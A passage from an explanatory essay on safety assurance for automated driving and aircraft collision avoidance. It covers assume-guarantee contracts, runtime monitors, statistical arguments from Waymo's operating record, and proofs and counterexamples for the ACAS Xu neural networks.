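C / C′ = ( A ∩ G′,  (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′) ).

The missing part may rely on the system's assumptions and the existing parts' guarantees. It must deliver the system's goal and satisfy the existing parts' assumptions. Here the brakes' guarantee holds only if a command arrives while the obstacle is at least 26.25 metres away. The car reaches that point (60 − 26.25) / 15 = 2.25 seconds after the detector's report, which gives the last row of the table.

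| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Clear weather, stationary obstacle | A report when the obstacle is 60 m ahead |
| Brakes | Dry road, speed of at most 15 m/s, a command while the obstacle is at least 26.25 m ahead | The car stops before the obstacle |
| Tracker | A report at 60 m, speed of at most 15 m/s | A command to the brakes within 2.25 s of the report |

The existing tracker cannot meet this contract. The engineers could speed it up, buy a detector that sees at least 71.25 metres, or limit the car to about 13 metres per second, at which even a 3-second delay leaves just enough room to stop. The speed limit in the tracker's contract also matters, because at 20 metres per second the tracker would have only 0.83 seconds, and at 25 the car could not stop within 60 metres even if the tracker were instantaneous.

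The STPA of the taxi led to a similar limit on the total time between a pedestrian's first step and the command to brake. A contract adds a number that the tracker's developers can test their component against without the rest of the car. But calculating that number required knowing that the car had a tracker.

### Finding assumptions by computer

Contracts also seem to need foresight. If two suppliers develop components A and B for general use without knowing about each other, each component's guarantees would match the other's assumptions only by luck. Rushby suggests that engineers calculate the weakest assumption under which a component still works, so that it can be used in any environment that meets that assumption. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines the weakest assumption for a component M and a property P as the one that an environment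 E satisfies exactly when M and E together satisfy P.

Rushby tried the idea on a *self-checking pair*, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends the same input x to two identical processors, each of which computes f(x). A checker compares the answers and shuts the pair down if they differ. The pair is known to fail if both processors break and produce the same wrong answer. Rushby wanted to know whether it could fail in other ways.

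The analysis began with no assumptions about faults, except that the checker was perfect. A program searched for any case in which the pair delivered a wrong answer without raising an alarm. Each time it found one, Rushby added an assumption that ruled the case out and ran the search again. The program could verify the design after four assumptions:

- If both processors are faulty, their answers differ.
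- If the distributor sends two different wrong inputs, y and z, to working processors, their answers differ.
- If the distributor sends a wrong input to a working processor and the right one to a faulty processor, their answers differ.
- If both processors receive the same input, it is the correct one.

Only the first was on the list beforehand. The distributor may be just a solder joint between two wires, but even that can send two different values. A poor joint can lower the voltage, so that one processor reads the weak signal as a 1 and the other reads it as a 0.

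The second assumption can fail even when both processors work correctly, because f may give the same answer for the different inputs y and z. Rushby thinks a simpler analysis would probably have missed this. Engineers often replace f with a simple function such as x + 1, which always gives different answers for different inputs and so hides the problem. A simple fix is for each processor to pass its input to the checker along with its answer, and for the checker to raise the alarm when the inputs differ. The third assumption fails only if two things break at once, which engineers may consider improbable. The fourth remains a condition on the distributor, and whoever uses the pair has to examine it.

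Although this design is small and its surroundings are nature rather than another supplier's product, the search found three assumptions that were not on the list. Nobody had to think of the solder joint, because the model let the distributor send any value to either processor and so covered bad joints along with every other cause of the same effect. Rushby calls discovering assumptions and analysing hazards "two sides of the same coin", which puts this work closer to Leveson's than their disagreement over method suggests.

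### Goals for the parts of a car

Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, derived goals for the key subsystems of a semi-autonomous car from a safety goal for the whole system. They then monitored an implementation of the vehicle for violations of both the system goal and the subsystem goals. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system goal but missed others, so meeting the subsystem goals did not fully ensure the system goal. Monitoring at both levels also revealed safety-related errors that human testers might not have noticed.

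Black and Koopman expected the subsystem goals to leave a gap. In their approach, the system's goal is equivalent to all the subsystem goals together plus an unknown remainder X, which engineers try to make as small as possible. Rushby objects that this seems to rest on "an impoverished view of how local goals compose when components interact". A list of separate goals leaves out how each component's behaviour depends on the others. In the stopping example, the detector's figure of 60 metres and the brakes' figure of 26.25 metres are both correct, and X is the tracker's 2.25 seconds, which an engineer can calculate using contracts.

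Rushby is right about the stopping example, where the engineer knows all three components. But X also stands for whatever nobody has thought of, which a contract cannot specify. Black and Koopman's result is evidence against monitoring only the parts, since monitors on the whole system caught violations that monitors on the parts missed.

### A theorem about traffic

In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) attempt to prove that any number of automated cars can share a road network without colliding. They divide driving into three situations, each with its own rules for controlling speed. In a road situation the car follows whatever is ahead of it, in a merging situation it joins a lane where others have priority, and in a crossing situation it passes through a junction. Overtaking counts as two merges, one out of the lane and one back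 into it.

The rules depend on a braking function B(v), the distance a car needs to stop from speed v. Bozga and Sifakis describe this function and a similar one for changes of speed as a kind of contract between the software that drives the car and the machinery that brakes and steers it. At every step, each car has a *free space*, a stretch of its route that ends at the vehicle or signal ahead, or sooner if a speed limit requires. The car must always be able to stop within that space.

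At a junction with a yield sign, the car first approaches so that it could still stop at the sign. It may cross only if

V × t + B(V) ≤ d,

where d is the distance from the junction to the nearest car on the priority road, V is the speed limit there, and t is the time the crossing will take. Suppose V is 15 metres per second, crossing takes 4 seconds, and cars slow by 3.4 metres per second every second, the figure Bozga and Sifakis use in their examples. The other car must then be at least 60 + 33 = 93 metres away. If the view down the road is shorter than that, the car has to imagine another one arriving at the speed limit from just beyond the edge of what it can see, and so it waits.

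The proof goes step by step, as in Abadi and Lamport's rule. If the traffic is safe at one moment, no two free spaces overlap. Each car then stays inside its own free space until the next step, so no cars collide and the new state is safe too. Traffic that starts safe therefore stays safe for any number of cars and any road layout that meets some conditions on the map, a result that no amount of testing could establish.

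The theorem's assumptions limit its use. All vehicles must obey the traffic rules and signal their lane changes. The only obstacles are vehicles and signals, which excludes pedestrians, cyclists and fallen branches. A separate perception component must supply an accurate map of everything nearby. Bozga and Sifakis call their remaining conditions mild, but one is that the furthest point a car can see on its route never moves closer. A bank of fog or a lorry turning into the road would violate this condition.

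In the example, a driver on the priority road going faster than 84 km/h, where the limit is about 50 km/h, could reach the junction while the automated car was still crossing. The distance in the formula leaves some room for milder speeding, but the theorem does not cover speeding. Bozga and Sifakis have not yet tested the design in simulation, which they name as a next step. For now, the theorem is a reason to believe in the method of proof, but it is little evidence of how safe such a car would be in a city.

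### Interactions nobody thought of

All of this work faces the objection that a contract cannot mention an interaction nobody thought of. Incer and colleagues start by fixing a "universe of behaviors", which contains every history that the model can describe. If those histories record wheel speeds and brake pressures but not where the pieces of a burst tyre go, no contract can forbid a piece from hitting the fuel tank. The algebra will still combine the contracts, but the resulting proof will be valid only on the assumption that tyres do not break up.

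Calculating the weakest assumption is a partial answer. In the self-checking pair, the model allowed any wrong value from the distributor, so it covered errors from causes that nobody had imagined. Engineers could do the same elsewhere, for example by modeling a fuel tank that can be punctured at any time for no stated reason. The analysis would then show what depends on an intact tank, and engineers would have to ask what could break it. But this works only for effects that engineers put into the model, and a model in which anything can go wrong at any time will not support much of a guarantee.

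Another answer is to check the assumptions while the system runs. Rushby proposes monitors that treat a component as failed when it violates an assumption, whatever the cause. Some aircraft systems already pair a complicated component with a very simple monitor that checks the safety property and shuts the component down if necessary. A simple enough monitor may have no faults at all. By a rough rule that Rushby takes from work with Bev Littlewood, the pair's failure rate is the main component's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor has any fault. If the main component fails once in 10,000 uses and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor has a fault, the pair fails about once in 10 million uses.

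Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends a run-time monitor for learned components, whose code engineers cannot trace back to written requirements. When the monitor detects unsafe or unexpected behaviour, the system switches to a safe alternative.

Cars are a harder case. *Certified Control* (2021) lists three properties that people want in a car's monitor: engineers can verify it, it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions, and it intervenes only when necessary. A simple monitor could ensure safety by never letting the car move, or avoid needless stops by never intervening. A useful monitor must do both while the car drives, so it needs to detect what is on the road. That generally takes a neural network, which makes the monitor about as hard to verify as the component it checks. *Certified Control* concludes that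 a conventional monitor cannot have all three properties, though it may still be worth having.

A monitor that shuts down a malfunctioning component also removes that component's function. An aircraft with several layers of backup often handles this loss well, but a car that stops on a railway crossing faces a new hazard. A better driving system can also make the car less safe if the monitor is no longer suited to it. For example, if the old software made ten dangerous errors and the monitor caught nine, one got through. If the new software makes four and the monitor catches one, three get through.

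Software tools can also help when two specifications already contain the necessary information but nobody has combined it. *Pacti* (2023) describes a program that calculates compositions and quotients, and reports an error when two contracts cannot be combined. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, divide a system into components, prove a contract for each one, and join the proofs into one for the whole system. With some human help, they did this for an industrial protocol at the database company MongoDB that no existing automatic method of this kind could handle. This is good evidence that the approach can work at scale for software, where the designers write down every permitted step, but no such list exists for traffic.

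Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extend Pacti to a class of contracts about behaviour over time and try it on automated emergency braking. Their supervisor chooses a speed according to the distance to the obstacle ahead, with a warning state at 10 to 15 metres and an urgent state at 10 metres or less. The vehicle component accepts a command to keep moving only if the speed is at least 2 metres per second. When Pacti combined the two contracts, it produced a condition that appeared in neither, which is that the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away whenever there is no warning. At 16 metres, for instance, the supervisor may command 1.6 metres per second, which is too slow for the vehicle component.

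Pacti took about a second to compute this result and a quotient. The exact answer cannot always be written as a contract of the same class, so Pacti returns a contract of that class that is sound but may be stricter or vaguer than necessary. On harder random test problems, Pacti found the exact answer 35% of the time for one of its two basic calculations and 79% for the other, and none of its results were wrong. Its running time rises steeply with the number of internal variables it has to remove. In one family of tests, it took 0.06 seconds for two variables, 27 seconds for six, and more than ten minutes for eight.

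The supervisor's contract already assumes that there is no warning beyond 15 metres. Together with the new condition, this means that the obstacle is never between 15 and 20 metres away at any time step. But a car driving towards a parked lorry cannot avoid that range. Even at the fastest speed the contracts allow, a car 20 metres away is still 15.5 metres away one second later. Narter and colleagues add the condition to the assumptions of their safety target, and Pacti then verifies that the supervisor and the vehicle meet the target. The verification is correct, but it does not cover the parked lorry. Most of the numbers are illustrative, and an engineer could easily repair the contracts by lowering the vehicle's minimum speed or starting the warning at 20 metres. However, an engineer first has to notice that no real road will meet the condition Pacti finds.

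## The case for judging the whole by its operating record

A car built to Narter and colleagues' contracts would meet the gap between 15 and 20 metres on its first approach to a parked lorry, whether or not an engineer had noticed it on paper. This is the attraction of judging a system by what happens in use. A hazard list contains the interactions that analysts thought of, and a proof covers those in its model. Miles driven and hours flown include the burst tyres, fog, speeding drivers and delays that nobody wrote down. Counting crashes measures their combined effect without requiring anyone to identify the interactions.

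The way some companies now build cars strengthens this argument. In a conventional design, a detector passes a list of objects to a planner, and engineers can write a contract at that boundary. In an end-to-end design, developers train one large neural network to turn camera images into steering and braking, adjusting all its internal numbers together. Some part of the network may do the work of the slow tracker in the stopping example, but nobody has specified where it is or what it must deliver to the next stage, and retraining can move it. Engineers therefore have no defined component to which they can apply the 2.25-second limit. They can still write contracts where the network meets the brakes, and some designs keep readable intermediate outputs, such as a list of nearby vehicles. But these boundaries are few, and most evidence about what happens between them has to come from driving,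 on the road or in simulation.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal event in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The chance of driving n miles without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record makes high values of p implausible, and the usual cut-off is the value at which such a record would come up only one time in twenty:

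(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Conversely, n event-free miles give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research institute RAND. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Even good cars will be in some fatal crashes, and proving a modest improvement takes far longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, a trial with an 80% chance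 of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". More common events are much easier to judge, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate of reported injuries.

Aviation's targets are even harder to demonstrate from operating experience. Regulators typically want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, more than any type of airliner has flown.

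The US road death rate for 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator. At that rate, autonomous cars would need to drive 272 million miles to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles because a lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate.

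Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, coincidentally close to the 272 million required. It did this while carrying passengers, with a fleet far larger than the one in RAND's example. But that requirement applies only to a record with no deaths. One death raises it to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to 572 million. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles.

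If Waymo's true death rate were a fifth of the national rate, the company would have about an 87% chance of driving 572 million miles with two deaths or fewer. At its recent pace of roughly 16 million miles a month, it will reach that distance around the start of 2028.

### What the robotaxi records show

Injuries are frequent enough to compare now. The most recent independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers. Waymo publishes its own running totals, and its researchers, Kusano and colleagues, published a peer-reviewed study in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that study's main results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss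 Re.

| Who produced it | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crash rates on ordinary streets in the same five areas | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death; 82% fewer with any injury |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Crash rates in the areas where Waymo operated | 85% fewer crashes with serious injury; 96% fewer at intersections |
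| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims, all drivers | 88% fewer claims for property damage; 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 222 billion human miles in the same places | 68% fewer crashes that a driver would normally report to police; 81% fewer with injury |

The main difficulty is that people leave many crashes unreported, while companies had to report even slight contacts until a rule change in 2025. IIHS dealt with this by reviewing 736 public-road crashes of automated cars and judging which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% qualified, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would still be about 74%.

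Empty Waymo cars and a baseline that includes drunk drivers and old cars also don't fully explain the good results. Some Waymo cars have no one in them to hurt, but airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also down by 82%. When Swiss Re compared Waymo with recent models only, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

The gains are uneven across crash types, however. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, regardless of fault, where human drivers would have had 1,024. There were 15 intersection crashes against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes against an expected 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash that falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of what remains. Front-to-rear crashes fell by less than the total, so they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth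 of the human total. These crashes depend on how one driver brakes and how another reacts, so part of the cause may lie in how the two interact.

Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. They are much weaker evidence about driverless cars in general, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS therefore could not calculate a rate for any other company, and a company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage.

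### New software and new cities

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo pools the miles from all releases, arguing that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers routinely pool different makers' versions of automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much good the service has done so far, but it is less useful for deciding whether to approve the next release. If only one month's driving counted, 16 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. A change in the rate of injury crashes is easier to detect, because human drivers would have about 60 in that distance and Waymo has been having about 11. A release that made injuries much more common would show up within weeks, but one that made deaths somewhat more common could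 go unnoticed for years.

A change meant to remove a fault can also fail. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix to 2,895 vehicles had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so none of this would have appeared in a table of crash rates.

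An operating record describes particular conditions, and these change from city to city. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 35% below it in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% above it in Austin. Waymo's later figures show 90% fewer injury crashes than its human baseline in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin, but the two sources count different crashes over different years. Waymo also adjusts its baseline towards the districts where its taxis drive most, and dense districts generally have more crashes. Neither source covers snow, and Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

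Waymo argues that each success builds confidence in its process for approving cars, and therefore in the results that process will give in other cities. But for that argument, the sample is five cities rather than 271 million miles. By the calculation used for miles, five successes out of five are compatible with failure in up to 45% of new cities. That calculation also assumes the five cities were selected at random, but Waymo chose them.

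### Faults that a whole fleet shares

The rule of three also assumes that miles are independent. Human driving comes close to meeting this assumption, since one driver's mistake seldom leads others to repeat it. But every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, every other car that encounters it can do the same.

This matters most for events that affect a whole city at once, such as an earthquake, a failed mobile network or the blackout that stranded Waymo cars around San Francisco. Adding taxis increases the miles driven but not the number of such events, so the relevant exposure is years of service in each city. Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the following four years, which gives it only about 15 city-years in total. A clean record over that period would rule out, with 95% confidence, only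 events that strike a given city more than about once in five years.

An average can hide such an event even after it has happened. Imagine a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year and kills no one in nine years out of ten. In the tenth year, a faulty update makes every car ignore red lights for ten minutes, and 15 people die. The fleet's long-run rate is 15 deaths in 2 billion miles, or 0.75 per 100 million, about a third below the human rate.

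Some shared failures never enter the crash figures. Waymo counts a car that stops unexpectedly in the road only if the car is then involved in a crash. If a hundred stopped taxis blocked a fire station and someone died because the fire engines were delayed, the injury rate would not change.

### Getting more out of the miles

Defenders of operating evidence have answers to several of these problems. Conservative Bayesian methods combine the miles with whatever else is known. Suppose that hazard analysis, proofs and simulation have left assessors 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate h. They commit themselves to nothing more, and the method fills in the rest as unfavourably as possible. If the car meets its target, its rate is taken to be exactly h/10. If it does not, its rate is taken to be just above h, the unsafe value most likely to produce a clean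 record. After n miles without a death, the assessors' confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers is then at least

0.9e^(−nh/10) / (0.9e^(−nh/10) + 0.1e^(−nh))

This approach reaches 95% confidence after about 75 million miles, compared with 272 million under the rule of three. Assessors who began 50% confident would need about 300 million, so the reduction depends on how strong the earlier evidence is. The approach can also partly count miles driven on old software, depending on how sure the assessors are that the new release is no worse. It does not help with shared faults, because the formula still treats every mile as independent.

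Staged deployment limits the harm while operators gather evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulation with scheduled reviews, so that regulators can change the requirements as results arrive. A company can also send each release to a few cars before the rest. This is a good defence against a bad update, but a small pilot cannot reveal problems that grow with the size of the fleet. For example, a thousand taxis that stop when the traffic lights fail can close a district, but in a pilot with ten taxis the same fault would only be a nuisance.

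Leading indicators are frequent events, such as emergency braking or near misses, that are supposed to give early warning of rare ones. Estimating any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, which for deaths at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. If near misses happened once every 100,000 miles, Waymo would collect 96 of them in under three weeks. But it is hard to know how an indicator relates to the harm. Waymo's human baseline has one crash with serious injury or death for every 18 or so injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were about three. The ratio overestimated serious crashes here, but it might underestimate them for another design of car.

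Someone also has to choose the indicators. Engineers will count illegal passes of school buses, or minutes spent blocking a fire station, only after they have thought of those hazards. Operating evidence was supposed to make it unnecessary to list hazards in advance.

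## Does a proof about a neural network keep aircraft apart?

A proof can cover situations too rare to appear in any operating record, if they fall within its assumptions. The oldest benchmark for proofs about neural networks is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have proved properties of these networks since 2017. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) showed that an aircraft following the networks' advice perfectly can still collide with another aircraft, even if the other flies straight.

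The networks are an early research prototype, as that title indicates. The versions of ACAS X that regulators have accepted look up their advice in a table of numbers. All the collisions described below occurred in computer simulations.

### From one table to 45 networks

Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air-traffic control, and it acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. Older equipment on airliners follows hand-written rules. For the ACAS X family, designers instead calculate the best advice in advance, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to each alert or change of advice. They assume that the other aircraft, called the intruder, accelerates at random and that pilots take a variable time to respond.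 A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision and scores every possible action in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the action with the best score.

The table for horizontal manoeuvres in ACAS Xu has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. There are five possible answers, called advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The others are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

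The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version 180 times smaller, which still held 600 million numbers and needed more than 2 gigabytes. That was too much for the certified computers already on aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. They therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores.

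Networks trained in the ordinary way gave the same turn advisory as the table only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close and a small error can swap them. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors in the direction that could cause a swap, which raised the figure to 90–94%. In simulations of millions of encounters, the networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

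The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 artificial neurons in six layers. Together the networks contain about 600,000 numbers, a thousandth of what the table held, and fit in 2.4 megabytes.

### Ten properties of a single answer

The first proofs about these networks came from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. The properties they examined have the form

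∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

Here x stands for the five inputs and f for the network. Each property is a small contract that requires the output to satisfy condition Q whenever the inputs satisfy condition P. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) states property 3 as a requirement that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Another property requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

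Testing cannot establish such a property, since the inputs can take infinitely many values. A proof is possible because each neuron just adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Fixing which of these two cases applies to every neuron turns the whole network into a linear formula that a standard algorithm can check. But 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. The Reluplex program avoids trying them all. It lets some neurons temporarily break their rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only when the repairs do not work, and many neurons never need splitting.

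The early proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished, but tools have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that still includes the ten original properties. Entrants check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, did most of the work on the tool that came second overall, over two months. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also uses the networks and calculates bounds on the probability that a single output violates property 2.

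All this work concerns one answer at one moment. An encounter can last a minute or more, and the system gives new advice every second. Each turn changes the next inputs, and the advice also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. If M is the motion of both aircraft over one second, then

xₖ₊₁ = M(xₖ, f(xₖ)),

and the property that people care about is that no xₖ is ever a collision, from any starting point.

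Property 3 does not imply this. Imagine a set of networks that advises strong left and strong right in alternate seconds. It never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies property 3 everywhere. But an aircraft following this advice at 200 feet per second would only swing between 0 and 3 degrees off course. In a minute it would drift about 310 feet sideways, so it would still pass within 500 feet of an intruder coming straight at it.

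Until a new version was introduced in 2026, the competition's file format could not express a property that uses the same network several times, so nobody could enter the question about whole encounters. A proof about the network also does not cover the steps before and after it. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that other software has to turn the real situation into the network's input numbers, and that tools often verify an idealised network with exact arithmetic, while the aircraft would run one that rounds.

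### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the whole loop was safe. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Real aircraft don't reliably meet any of these conditions, but a safe system should at least work under them. The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the one that failed when two aircraft each avoided the other.

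Bak and Tran started from the collisions, because following every possible encounter forwards would mean tracking a huge number of situations, nearly all of them harmless. They counted a state as a collision if the two aircraft had no vertical separation and were less than 500 feet apart horizontally, which is aviation's horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision. They divided these states into 1,267,200 small cells according to one aircraft's position and heading, both speeds, the last advisory, and whether the two aircraft were already at the same height or still converging vertically.

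They also rounded the inputs to each network, which is called *quantisation*. At first they rounded distances to the nearest 500 feet, speeds to the nearest 100 feet per second and angles to the nearest 1.5 degrees. Rounding leaves a limited number of possible inputs in any region, so the program can run the network on each one. It does not need to analyse the neurons, so the method works for a network of any design.

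In one of the collisions they found, the aircraft end up 254 feet apart, and the last advisory was strong right. A backward step undoes that last second by turning the advised aircraft's heading back 3 degrees and moving both aircraft back along their paths, to a point where they are 1,299 feet apart. The program then runs five networks on this earlier state, one for each advisory that might have come before strong right. If any of them would have advised strong right, the aircraft could have come from this state, and the program goes back another second. Otherwise, the aircraft could not have reached the collision that way, and the program stops following that branch.

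If a branch traces back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, and the system is not yet active, it is a complete path from a normal start to a collision. If every branch ends before reaching that distance, the rounded system is safe. But a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. If the aircraft don't collide in the replay, Bak and Tran make the rounding finer and search again. They prove that repeating this will eventually either show that the rounded system is safe or find a collision in the original system.

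### What the search found

The first search usually found a collision in the original networks within a minute on a computer with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail, including two from later searches over narrower ranges of speed.

| Aircraft's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the two still came within 309 feet |
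| 114 | 1,100 | The system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept ordering a right turn in the last seconds, and they came within 499 feet |
| 111 | 390 | Late in a 159-second encounter, the advice switched from weak left to strong right |

The second case is the most worrying because the system's turn created the collision. The intruder was coming from behind and, based on the published starting positions and speeds, would have passed about 4,260 feet away if the aircraft had held its course. Instead, the system kept the aircraft turning right for 54 seconds, through nearly 90 degrees.

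In the fourth case, the advice changed as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. The network receives the intruder's direction as a number between −180 and 180 degrees, so the number jumped from one end of the scale to the other although the intruder had barely moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. A proof of all ten properties would not have ruled out the collision, because none of them concerns a sequence of answers.

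Unrealistic speeds are at most a partial defence of the networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the ACAS X limit on ground speed as 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The intruder exceeds this limit in the first three cases. But the networks were trained for speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, and the fourth intruder flew at only about 230 knots.

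Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system is safe against every intruder in the networks' range when the aircraft itself flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cells. The third collision in the table occurs just below those speeds, at 964 feet per second. Under the 600-knot limit, the proof applies only to aircraft flying at almost the maximum speed, which excludes nearly all the flying an unmanned aircraft would do.

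The proof covers the system with rounding, so it would apply in flight only if engineers built the same rounding into the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest that building it in might appeal to certifiers, since a rounded network behaves like a large table. The analysis also checks for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second would cross a danger zone 1,000 feet wide in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

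### What 150 million simulated encounters missed

Researchers had already tested the compressed networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, using realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and found a near mid-air collision in roughly one in 10,000. Those results could not show whether the noise or the networks caused the near collisions. Bak and Tran repeated the simulations without noise, choosing starting positions and speeds at random across the whole range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same height, and another 100 with the aircraft converging vertically.

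When the two aircraft were at the same height, each batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. Nearly all involved a slow aircraft, averaging 133 feet per second, and a fast intruder, averaging 998. When the aircraft converged vertically, about one in 21 million encounters ended in a collision.

The simulations showed that the system was unsafe, but they were misleading about the speeds at which collisions could happen. In 150 million encounters at the same height, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second. About 116 million of those encounters would have had slower intruders, so the rule of three would put their collision rate below roughly one in 39 million. That bound may well be correct, but collisions with slower intruders were still possible, and the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. With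 vertical convergence, the fastest aircraft in any simulated collision was flying at 343 feet per second, while the search found a collision with one flying at 964.

It is harder to say how much such rare cases matter. The standard safety measure for these systems is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose that 100 near mid-air collisions would happen without a system, and that the system prevents 95 of them but causes three new ones. Its risk ratio is 0.08, which is very good. Bak and Tran object that the ratio does not show the three that the system caused. Their own method finds collisions but does not estimate how often they would happen in real traffic. A regulator would need both kinds of evidence, and would also have to decide whether a system may ever steer an aircraft into a collision that would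 not otherwise have happened.

### Networks that match the table exactly

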